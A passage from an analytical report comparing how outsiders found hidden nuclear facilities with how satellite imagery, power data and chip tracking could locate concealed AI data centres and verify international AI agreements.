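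| Step | Remote sensing | People or stolen material | Purchases | Mixed or disputed | Owner | None or not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Location | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Identification | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Satellites and aircraft clearly lead only at the second step, locating the facility. They located nine of the 14, although at al-Kibar in Syria they first needed a tip about the region. They could have provided the initial cue in anywhere from one case to nine, depending on how the uncertain and secret entries are resolved. For example, Hansen lists Syria among the cases that began with a chance sighting, but American officials described years of suspicion about North Korean contacts before anyone found the building.

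Remote sensing alone identified two diffusion plants, a test site and a silo field, all of them large or distinctive from above, but no centrifuge plants. Natanz came closest, because a satellite photographed its halls while they were still open pits, but analysts also had purchase records to help them. The decisive evidence came from a defector for the calutrons at Tarmiya and from stolen photographs for the disguised reactor at al-Kibar.

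Nearly all the confirmations came from people who went inside or from disclosures. Inspectors or visitors confirmed seven of the sites, and disclosures by the owner or a former employee confirmed five. Some disclosures appeared in unexpected places, such as a scientific paper estimating the radiation doses of workers at Jinkouhe. According to Arms Control Wonk, the paper supports the Chinese histories that date the site's start to 1970.

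These detection times suggest that concealment works, at least for a while. Outsiders identified the silos within months and the open pits at Natanz within a year or two, but they took about six years to identify al-Kibar and up to seven to identify Fordow. The hall at Yongbyon took only 19 months because North Korea chose to show it to Hecker. Without that tour, it might have stayed unidentified for years longer.

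### Other people's counts

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary inspection powers did not start any of these investigations. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. Iraq was the exception because the UN Security Council had given inspectors far wider powers there after the 1991 war.

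That is good evidence that the IAEA depends on governments, but it doesn't show how the governments got their information. A tip could have come from a satellite, a spy or an intercepted call. The North Korean entry is also debatable. In 1992 the agency's own analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, which gave inspectors their own reason to suspect hidden sites.

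Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, compared American, British, West German and East German estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. The American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the German ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

Estimating a country's progress correctly is easier than finding a particular plant. Analysts could rightly judge that Israel was able to build a bomb without knowing how many it had. The table therefore can't test the 90 percent figure. However, its share of false alarms is much larger than Bollfrass's ratio would suggest. Outsiders missed at least six of the sites, or underestimated their size or readiness, compared with four false alarms. This is probably partly because false alarms that lead to a war or a diplomatic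 crisis become famous, and famous cases are easy to collect.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo disputes that underestimates are the norm. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, he sees the error over Iraq in 2002 as part of a decades-old pattern of exaggerating nuclear threats. The two scholars may be looking at different kinds of mistake, since analysts can underestimate what a programme has already built while overestimating how soon it will produce a bomb. For example, Hansen recalls that the head of the CIA told Congress in 1992 that Iran might have nuclear weapons by 2000.

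Bollfrass also found that agencies' estimates were less accurate for large programmes and for those that imported a lot of equipment. The second result is surprising because purchases should leave evidence, but working out what a buyer has achieved with the equipment is evidently harder than seeing the order. American and British intelligence, for example, watched Khan's early buying for Pakistan and still underestimated the country's progress. Stricter inspections improved estimates, even when inspectors were only checking declared plants, because their presence made secret work harder to hide.

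### Why the table does not give a success rate

Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many hidden facilities existed, including those nobody has found. If outsiders had found ten plants, the table would look the same whether two others remained hidden (a success rate of 83 percent) or ten did (50 percent).

Some nuclear facilities are certainly undiscovered at any given time. When Israel seized Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, the files revealed further facilities and equipment that the IAEA had not known about, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Small centrifuge plants are the most likely to go undetected. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.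 A state that did so would make few suspicious purchases, and Kemp considers detecting such a programme "enormously difficult".

Undiscovered plants also distort the detection times. If outsiders find five plants after two years each and five others are still hidden after a decade, the average for the known plants is two years, which is almost useless for predicting how long a new plant would stay secret.

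Secrecy about sources affects who gets credit for the plants that outsiders found. American officials did not want to reveal how they knew about Natanz, and Arms Control Wonk suggests this is partly why the exiles kept the credit. Evidence about agents can take decades to emerge. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, drawing on a New Yorker article, reports that Iranian defectors with access to Natanz worked for the CIA. Gary Samore, a former Obama administration official, recalled detailed intelligence, including blueprints, but could not trace any item to a particular defector. Some evidence may never emerge. Hansen notes that in 2007 the Swiss government destroyed the electronic files of the CIA's agents in the Khan network.

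This probably makes human sources look less important than they were. A government can publish a satellite picture with little risk once everyone knows it has satellites, but a detail from a private meeting can identify the person who passed it on. Some of the three cues marked as not public in the table could therefore have come from human sources.

Governments also choose what to reveal and when. In The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, the security analyst Thomas Saether explains that an intelligence service might keep a find secret because the owner, once warned, could add air defences or start building another plant elsewhere. After private researchers published the Chinese silos, US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, all but confirmed the find on Twitter. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think it had probably known about the silos for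 much longer and kept quiet, either to protect its methods or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy. Agencies may have made other finds they haven't disclosed, so the public record may undercount their discoveries.

The owner may also want a site to be seen, which makes its discovery a weak test of detection. Some analysts thought China wanted outsiders to see the silos, so that an enemy would have to guess which ones held missiles. Saether describes two digging operations that the Lebanese group Hezbollah made no effort to hide in 2006, and that some analysts thought were decoys.

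Including easy targets flatters the satellites further. Without the silos and the South African test site, remote sensing alone identified two sites out of 12, and both were diffusion plants. Even test sites can defeat it. Hansen describes four occasions on which India prepared tests at Pokhran, in its western desert:

- In 1974 American analysts thought the drilling was a search for water or oil, and the test surprised them.
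- In 1982 the United States knew of the preparations, and India cancelled two tests.
- In 1995 American intelligence followed the work closely, and India again held back after American protests.
- In 1998 India buried its cables, worked at night or between satellite passes and returned vehicles to the same places each morning. Its tests took Washington by surprise.

Two successes in four attempts is a modest record for a site analysts already knew about. India may also have learned from the American protests in 1982 and 1995 what it needed to hide.

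Finally, a method can have a poor record because it has rarely been used. Distant air sampling did not expose any of the 14 real sites, but *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reports that no state or agency had deployed a robust system for that purpose. It attributes this to cost, weak detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. Kemp has proposed a system for finding enrichment plants. Uranium gas that leaks into moist air forms a dust called uranyl fluoride, which is unique to uranium processing. He told MIT News' *Explained* that cheap, sealed boxes placed around a country could detect this dust, which could then be traced to a few buildings using weather data. The detectors would have to be far more sensitive than existing ones. He also warned that a country could take steps to hide its emissions, and according to the 2016 review,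 long-term verification will probably need other methods.

### How many suspicious tunnels are nuclear?

A good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing being sought is rare. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a country has 2,000 suspicious tunnels and one in 200 is nuclear, which makes ten. Analysts studying satellite images flag 90 percent of the nuclear tunnels and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest:

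nuclear tunnels flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

other tunnels flagged = 1,990 × 0.05 = 99.5

share of flagged tunnels that are nuclear = 9 ÷ (9 + 99.5) ≈ 8 percent

An analyst who correctly classifies 90 percent of nuclear tunnels and 95 percent of the others would therefore be wrong about 11 of every 12 tunnels flagged as nuclear. The 90 percent figure is also too high for a small centrifuge plant. If images revealed only 30 percent of the nuclear tunnels, the share of flagged tunnels that were nuclear would fall from about 8 percent to 3 percent.

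Now suppose a second source, such as a network of informants, has the same accuracy. Its effect depends on whether its errors are independent of the first source's.

| Tunnels on the list | Nuclear | Other | Share that are nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspicious tunnels | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Flagged from images | 9 | 99.5 | 8% |
| Also flagged by an independent source | 8.1 | 5.0 | 62% |
| Also flagged by a source that repeats half of the mistakes | 8.1 | 49.8 | 14% |

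An independent source can turn a poor list of suspected nuclear tunnels into one worth acting on, although about two of the ten real ones are lost. A source that repeats half of the image analysts' mistakes barely improves the list. This kind of dependence is common. At Kumchang-ri, the spoil heaps, the dam and the soldiers all came with one big construction project, so one innocent explanation could account for them all. The NCRI's pictures of tunnels near Qazvin were also not an independent check on its claim about centrifuges.

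North Korea shows why the proportion of innocent tunnels matters. 38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* estimates that the country has scores of underground facilities and hundreds of smaller tunnel systems. It describes one site dug into a low hill beside the nuclear centre between 2004 and 2006. Outside analysts did not describe it publicly until about 2020, and they still could not tell what it was for. They saw no power lines or ventilation shafts, so it is less likely to be a large plant, but it could be a store or a shelter. Arms Control Wonk's *Hagap (하갑) UGF* discusses another large underground site, which the United States noticed at around the same time as Kumchang-ri. Lewis has considered whether it houses centrifuges but could not say for sure. These sites belong in neither half of the table, because outsiders do not know whether they are finds or false alarms.

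Human sources do not always supply the independent check. 38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* compares satellite images with maps based on a defector's account of underground stores, where he said North Korea hid equipment from inspectors. Analysts struggled to find tunnel entrances at the places marked, but they found tunnels near Yaksan, one of the areas he had named. A power or utility line ran to one of these tunnels. This partial match could easily be chance, because the district has many tunnels. By 2019 North Korea had hidden the entrances near Yaksan under vegetation, so analysts who started looking then would have had less to compare with his account.

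Visits can answer questions that images and informants cannot, but inspectors can make only a limited number. According to MIT News, the IAEA used its wider powers to make at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared nuclear programme in the three years to 2018. Under the illustrative figures, inspectors would visit about 12 tunnels for each nuclear one they found if they chose from images alone, but fewer than two if they also had an independent second source. After the leak about Kumchang-ri, the United States spent seven months negotiating access to that one site.

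## What can be seen of large data centres from outside

A large data centre is much easier to see than a centrifuge hall in a tunnel. It stands above ground, can cover tens of football fields, and usually has cooling equipment outside its walls. Most owners also announce their sites, so the published studies mainly test what satellites can measure at known locations.

### Halls, fans and substations

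The computers fill one or more halls, usually the largest buildings on the site. A warehouse can look similar from above, except that it has lorries and loading bays around its edges. The table draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* and on the work of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps AI data centres.

| Part | What a satellite picture shows | What can mislead an analyst |
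|---|---|---|
| Data hall | A large building with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans on top | Other cooling equipment also has large fans |
| Chillers | Boxes, often with many small fans | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | They resemble shipping containers |
| Substation | A concrete lot with transformers and steel frames | Some stand inside buildings, especially in China and hot, dry countries |
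| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from elsewhere |

Most of these parts are recognisable at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but counting the fans requires about 30 centimetres, close to the best that commercial satellites offer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* recommends looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because a factory or warehouse rarely has all three. Smaller data centres often occupy ordinary commercial buildings and may lack these features.

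### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

CIA analysts estimated the output of Soviet enrichment plants from their power lines. Epoch estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, which has to remove the heat the machines produce. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch often has little other information about power.

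Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. It then uses manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. "IT power" in its formulas means the power for the computing equipment alone:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power of the site = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

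The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. The second formula adds the electricity used by cooling and other equipment, and uses the lower multiplier for big operators such as Google and Amazon.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, and the industry's standard conversion allows three gallons a minute for each 4,396 watts of cooling:

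144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

Few estimates are likely to be that close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch had another estimate, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of it, but Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data. A further analysis suggests that four in five estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true value behind an estimate of 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140.

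Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch first estimated 1,500 megawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building that size, because analysts had treated its air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. Amazon's standard design causes the opposite problem, because it has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

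### Ajman: a building behind its announced schedule

In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite pictures of this well-documented site with the company's statements.

A picture from May 2024, before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that indicated a data centre. Another, taken the day before the announcement, showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, which was consistent with Khazna's claim that work had begun.

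On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. Pictures showed that the foundations were unfinished on 3 April and that work on them continued in May and June. In late August the steel frame was at best nearly complete, and part of the eastern end was still bare. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. The satellite images showed that it could not meet that date, but the company had already postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026 in its April statement. The images were more useful for checking the claim about the steel than for revealing the delay.

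### Memphis: counting turbines against permits

The Federation's other case was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had publicised it as the world's largest AI supercomputer, so finding it did not require satellite images. The study used pictures to check its equipment rather than its construction schedule.

The city's electric utility had labelled two substations on a public satellite picture, one supplying 8 megawatts and the other planned for 150. The Federation saw a third substation about the size of the larger one and inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts. This matched a request for another 150 megawatts that the utility had disclosed in May 2025, but the study was written after the disclosure, so the match is not a blind test. Epoch calculated a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the site from its cooling equipment, compared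 with a published figure of 300. The study's author had also helped analyse images for Epoch's map, so the two groups' work overlaps.

Aerial photographs had more effect in a dispute over gas turbines. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 on 9 April 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The centre, a legal group that opposed the turbines, arranged the flight. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running.

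Ordinary photographs could not show which turbines were running, so the centre arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in operation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite picture from October showed 12. The original count of 35 came from an aircraft, but the Federation notes that a satellite image could also have provided it.

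The news organisation Floodlight has since used a thermal camera in the same way. Its *'A different set of rules'* describes its drone footage of xAI's turbines in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. These cameras recorded heat from power generation, not from the computers, and their operators already knew where to point them.

### How Epoch AI finds the sites on its map

Epoch's map covers 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images to find their exact locations and measure the equipment.

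In Mississippi, for example, a New York Times report alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite pictures of the area and found a large patch of cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The news report prompted the search and gave an approximate location, as the regional tip did for al-Kibar.

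Epoch came closest to finding a site by imagery alone in New Albany, Ohio. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. But a data centre they already knew about had led them to the area. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too ordinary.

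Epoch estimates that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90 percent confidence interval 30 to 79 percent), up from 15 percent a year earlier. Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, mostly covers the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so capacity missing from the map is not necessarily hidden, despite the word "hidden" in 404 Media's headline. Epoch acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. The many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing capacity.

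Later company documents can sometimes be used to check the map. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a September 2025 picture of xAI's second Memphis data centre that shows 121 chillers, which could support about 200 megawatts. A later company filing gave about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts for the site's first group of machines. The filing supports the power estimate based on cooling, but it is a weaker check on the number of chips, because an earlier version of the map had taken its figure of 110,000 partly from Musk's own posts.

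### Horinger: separating AI halls from ordinary ones

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Work began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and satellite pictures show that villages were cleared to make room. The campus was therefore public knowledge from the start, but outsiders lacked a good estimate of its computing capacity.

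Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings had far fewer cooling towers, and some had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so with so little cooling, these buildings were unlikely to hold many of them. That left four apparently complete buildings in the other zones, with enough cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

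The pictures also indicated which buildings were running. In March 2026 water vapour hung above some of the cooling towers at one building, much as it had above the reactor towers at Tomsk in 1971. Some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, a sign that they were turning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so the blades of a moving fan appear in a different place in each colour. Cars parked outside one building were a weaker sign of activity. By August three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. A local government announcement indicated that the fourth was complete, and Epoch expected it to start in December.

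Cooling capacity does not show how full the halls are. Epoch allows for this with a reported figure for the wider Horinger area, where about 76 percent of the racks are occupied:

286 megawatts × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts

This is almost exactly the 216 megawatts that Epoch projects for the four buildings together. The three already operating account for 170.

The pictures don't show which chips are inside either. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. They estimated that the campus had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common measure, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. On the central estimate, Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity.

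### Heat from computing sites

The heat from a data centre hardly shows in coarse satellite images. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a study of 12 data centres near Tokyo using 13 years of thermal images. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to notice, the temperature change directly over the buildings was negligible. Across clusters several kilometres wide, it was less than 0.3 degrees.

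During the day the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 degrees cooler after a data centre opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it had replaced. In other climates the surface warmed at night, but the warming began during construction, before any servers were running. Warehouses had a similar effect. Someone searching for warm ground could therefore miss a working data centre or mistake a building site for one.

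An earlier study led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge had linked data centres to warming of the surrounding land by 2 degrees on average and by as much as 9. According to the Uptime Institute, a data centre industry body, the analysis implicitly attributed this warming to waste heat from cooling. The Tokyo study calculated that such warming would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites can release. The Tokyo study's lead author works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the result, but the energy calculation is a strong objection to the earlier claim.

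Sharper thermal cameras can pick out individual pieces of equipment. In December 2025, SatVu released a 3.5-metre-resolution heat image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). It shows heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). A thermal camera cannot see what the computers are doing, so SatVu, which sells such images, went too far in saying the image revealed "true operational activity inside" the centre.

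SatVu also described the activity as near-real-time, but the picture came from HotSat-1, whose camera had failed before the release, as Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports. SatVu called the centre one of the largest in the United States, so the image is evidence about monitoring a prominent site, not finding an unknown one.

### A data centre, a reactor and Fordow

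According to Epoch AI, a data centre with a total capacity of 100 megawatts would typically use 60 to 80 megawatts on average because of idle time and maintenance. The table compares its heat with that of a reactor able to make one significant quantity of plutonium a year and that of an enrichment plant the size of Fordow. The figure for Fordow assumes 3,000 centrifuges using 30 watts each.

| | Heat released | Data centre's heat as a multiple |
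|---|---|---|
| 100-megawatt data centre, average use | 60–80 megawatts | – |
| Small plutonium reactor | 30 megawatts | 2–2.7 |
| Plant the size of Fordow | 0.09 megawatts | 670–890 |

The comparison with Fordow is the same for electricity use as for heat, because data centres and centrifuges both turn nearly all their power into heat. Even if Fordow used ten times as much power as assumed here, the data centre would still use at least 67 times as much.

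A reactor is a closer match to a large data centre in total heat, but it usually releases that heat through one cooling system into a river or a tower, whereas a data centre may spread it across hundreds of fans. Colossus 2 relies on air-cooled equipment, which produces no steam plume. The 100 megawatts announced for Ajman, spread over 100,000 square metres, comes to 1,000 watts per square metre. That is less than half the figure for the diffusion plants at Lanzhou and Portsmouth, but more than twice the highest estimate for the centrifuge plant at Almelo.

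The largest data centres now compare in electrical power with the biggest Cold War plants. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has an IT power capacity of 1,037 megawatts, about as much as Charles Reeves estimated for the Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1959.

### What size leaves open

A site's power sets a rough limit on how much computing it can do, but the limit depends on which chips it uses. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1,175 H100s per megawatt of IT power, and Horinger about 476. If an observer measured 100 megawatts of IT power at an unknown site, its chips could therefore be equivalent to about 48,000 H100s or about 118,000.

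Power use also reveals little about whether a site runs AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are larger than that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Horinger suggests this is slightly too pessimistic, because the cooling equipment helped to separate halls that could hold dense AI servers from halls that probably did not. But bitcoin mines can also need a lot of cooling, and Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's documents for evidence that the campus had servers designed for AI.

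Even the total capacity of a country's data centres can be uncertain. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked over 1,000 facilities and estimates the total at more than 24 gigawatts, but it sells this kind of data and so benefits from the disagreement between estimates.

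Identifying who uses the machines usually takes evidence beyond what can be seen from outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's IT power at 237 megawatts but marks its suspected user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic, a rival developer, and the coding company Cursor also use it. Epoch could follow the site's growth through its cooling equipment and turbines, but it learned about those customers from company announcements.

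## How far the nuclear record applies to concealed computation

Outsiders have mostly studied data centres whose owners announced them. An international agreement to limit AI would also depend on finding hidden ones, and several researchers have used nuclear history to judge whether that is possible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the basic reason for optimism. Training the most capable systems takes huge computing resources, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they are physical.

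For outsiders to find hidden computing as they found hidden nuclear plants, six things have to be true:

1. The facility is large.
2. It gives off a signature that reveals its purpose.
3. Few innocent sites look like it.
4. Its owner depends on outside suppliers and many workers.
5. Outsiders detect it before it has done its work.
6. An inspection can settle any remaining doubt.

Many of the nuclear plants that outsiders found failed at least one of these tests. Centrifuge plants, for example, could be small and look ordinary.

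### Size and power

Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that training a model with 10^27 arithmetic operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, even if they never stopped. With cooling, they would take up at least 5,000 square metres and draw 32 megawatts on average, about 350 times the power of an enrichment plant the size of Fordow.

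Outsiders would probably notice an undisguised data centre above a certain size, which *How to Catch a GPU* puts at about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. The figure rests on one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones. For disguised sites, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Al-Kibar supports this caution, because analysts had pictures of the building for about two years without recognising it as a reactor.

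Future sites may also be smaller, because better algorithms reduce the computing that a given model needs. Newer training methods also let groups of chips in different places train the same model while exchanging updates only occasionally. The Soviet switch from diffusion to centrifuges, which American analysts missed, similarly made enrichment harder to notice.

Parshall tests how well electricity records could reveal small, scattered sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling continuously draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 million kilowatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. The utility compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Small computing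 sites that shared a meter with a larger business would be harder to detect. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding them would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

Those figures depend on grid operators wanting to find the site. That is a reasonable assumption when a private developer is hiding from its own government, which is Parshall's main concern. But in most of the nuclear cases, the government was hiding the plant and controlled the electricity supply. Foreign analysts looking for a site hidden by a government would be closer to the position of Charles Reeves, who studied the Soviet grid from abroad. An international agency could also hardly make 30,000 visits a year, which is far more than the IAEA ever made to suspect places in Iran.

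### Traces and look-alikes

Computing gives off heat and noise, as many kinds of machinery do, but nothing as distinctive as krypton-85 or particles of enriched uranium. If an owner removed the chips before inspectors arrived, swabs from the empty hall could not show that anyone had trained a model there.

The closest thing to a signature is the way a site's electricity use varies over time. Parshall cites Kimpson and colleagues, who found that readings from a facility's meter can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. If inspectors could read the meter, they could detect training at a site that its owner had declared for another purpose, but they could not tell from the readings whether that training was permitted.

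Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centres, because their heat is difficult to mask. But the thermal images of data centres and nuclear plants published so far have mainly helped analysts monitor sites they already knew about.

Many lawful sites use power in much the same way as a concealed data centre would. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. Some detection methods may not distinguish an underground data centre from other construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Analysts faced the same difficulty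 at Kumchang-ri.

An agreement could require lawful operators to register, so that inspectors would have to explain only the remaining large electrical loads. Parshall assumes that data centres and cryptocurrency mines have already been declared, and counts about fifty American industrial sites big enough to mask a 20,000-chip site. Inspectors could visit all fifty, whereas they could not visit every tunnel in North Korea.

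### Suppliers and staff

The chip trade gives outsiders an advantage they lacked with centrifuges, which Kemp thought nearly any state could build without foreign help. Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of firms. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* describes building a secret factory for the best AI chips as infeasible at present.

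Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could account for all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. An order for AI chips also attracts less suspicion than an order for maraging steel, because millions of chips go to lawful customers.

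Smuggling can leave the official records far from complete. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, less than half the central estimate.

A large workforce does not guarantee that a secret programme will be exposed. Iraq kept its calutrons secret until after the war, even though its programme employed some 27,000 people. Small data centres need few staff, so fewer people could reveal them. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying and protecting whistleblowers, citing three people who received $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. American law supported those informants, but an engineer at a secret government site would take a much greater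 risk.

### Ten methods for checking an agreement

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods of detecting forbidden data centres or training runs and group them by the cooperation each needs. The last column of the table gives a similar example from the nuclear cases.

| Method | Cooperation needed | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | None | U-2 photographs of Tomsk |
| Whistleblowers | None | The engineer who fled Iraq |
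| Energy monitoring | None | Reeves's study of the Soviet grid |
| Customs data | None | Vacuum pumps for Iraq, seized in 1989 |
| Financial intelligence | None | No clear example |
| Inspecting data centres | Access to sites | IAEA visits to Natanz |
| Inspecting chip factories | Access to sites | Checks on Iran's centrifuge workshops, until 2021 |
| Inspecting AI developers | Access to sites | Interviews and files on Iraq's aluminium tubes |
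| Tracking where chips are | Rules on chip design | Seals on declared nuclear material |
| Chips that report forbidden uses | Rules on chip design | No clear example |

Wasil and colleagues accept that every method can fail, and hope that using several together will make up for the failures of each. Combining infrared images with electricity records would add little, because both depend on power use and both would wrongly flag a bitcoin mine. An informant or a customs record would be a better check on either.

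Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely less on pictures. They propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The proposal uses satellite images only as a supplement. It covers only sites that use thousands of chips for several months. The three layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal accomplices. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat.

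### How much computing could stay hidden

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown". The group also estimated, with 80 percent confidence, that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could secretly hold back between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate is quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

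The median estimate equals 1.5 million H100s, more than Colossus 2 has today. For that to be under 1.4 percent of the total, the world would need chips equal to at least 107 million H100s, about five times the stock at the end of 2025, so the estimate describes a future with many more chips. It also covers only the diversion of the chips, not the chance that someone later finds the site where they run.

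In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains that the two governments would trace 98.5 percent of chips, mainly through manufacturers' customer records and the size of the largest data centres. The group calculates that whoever held the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This assumes that the agreement also slows progress in algorithms, since a secret project could use any advances that leaked. One reader objected that such a project could rediscover the forbidden algorithms itself. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

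Chip smuggling is another reason for caution. The smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, were about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects to go missing. But many of them may be in data centres that China would declare under an agreement.

Parshall approaches the problem by setting a deadline for detection. A very long training run is not worth starting, because a later run with better hardware and methods would overtake it. The limit is:

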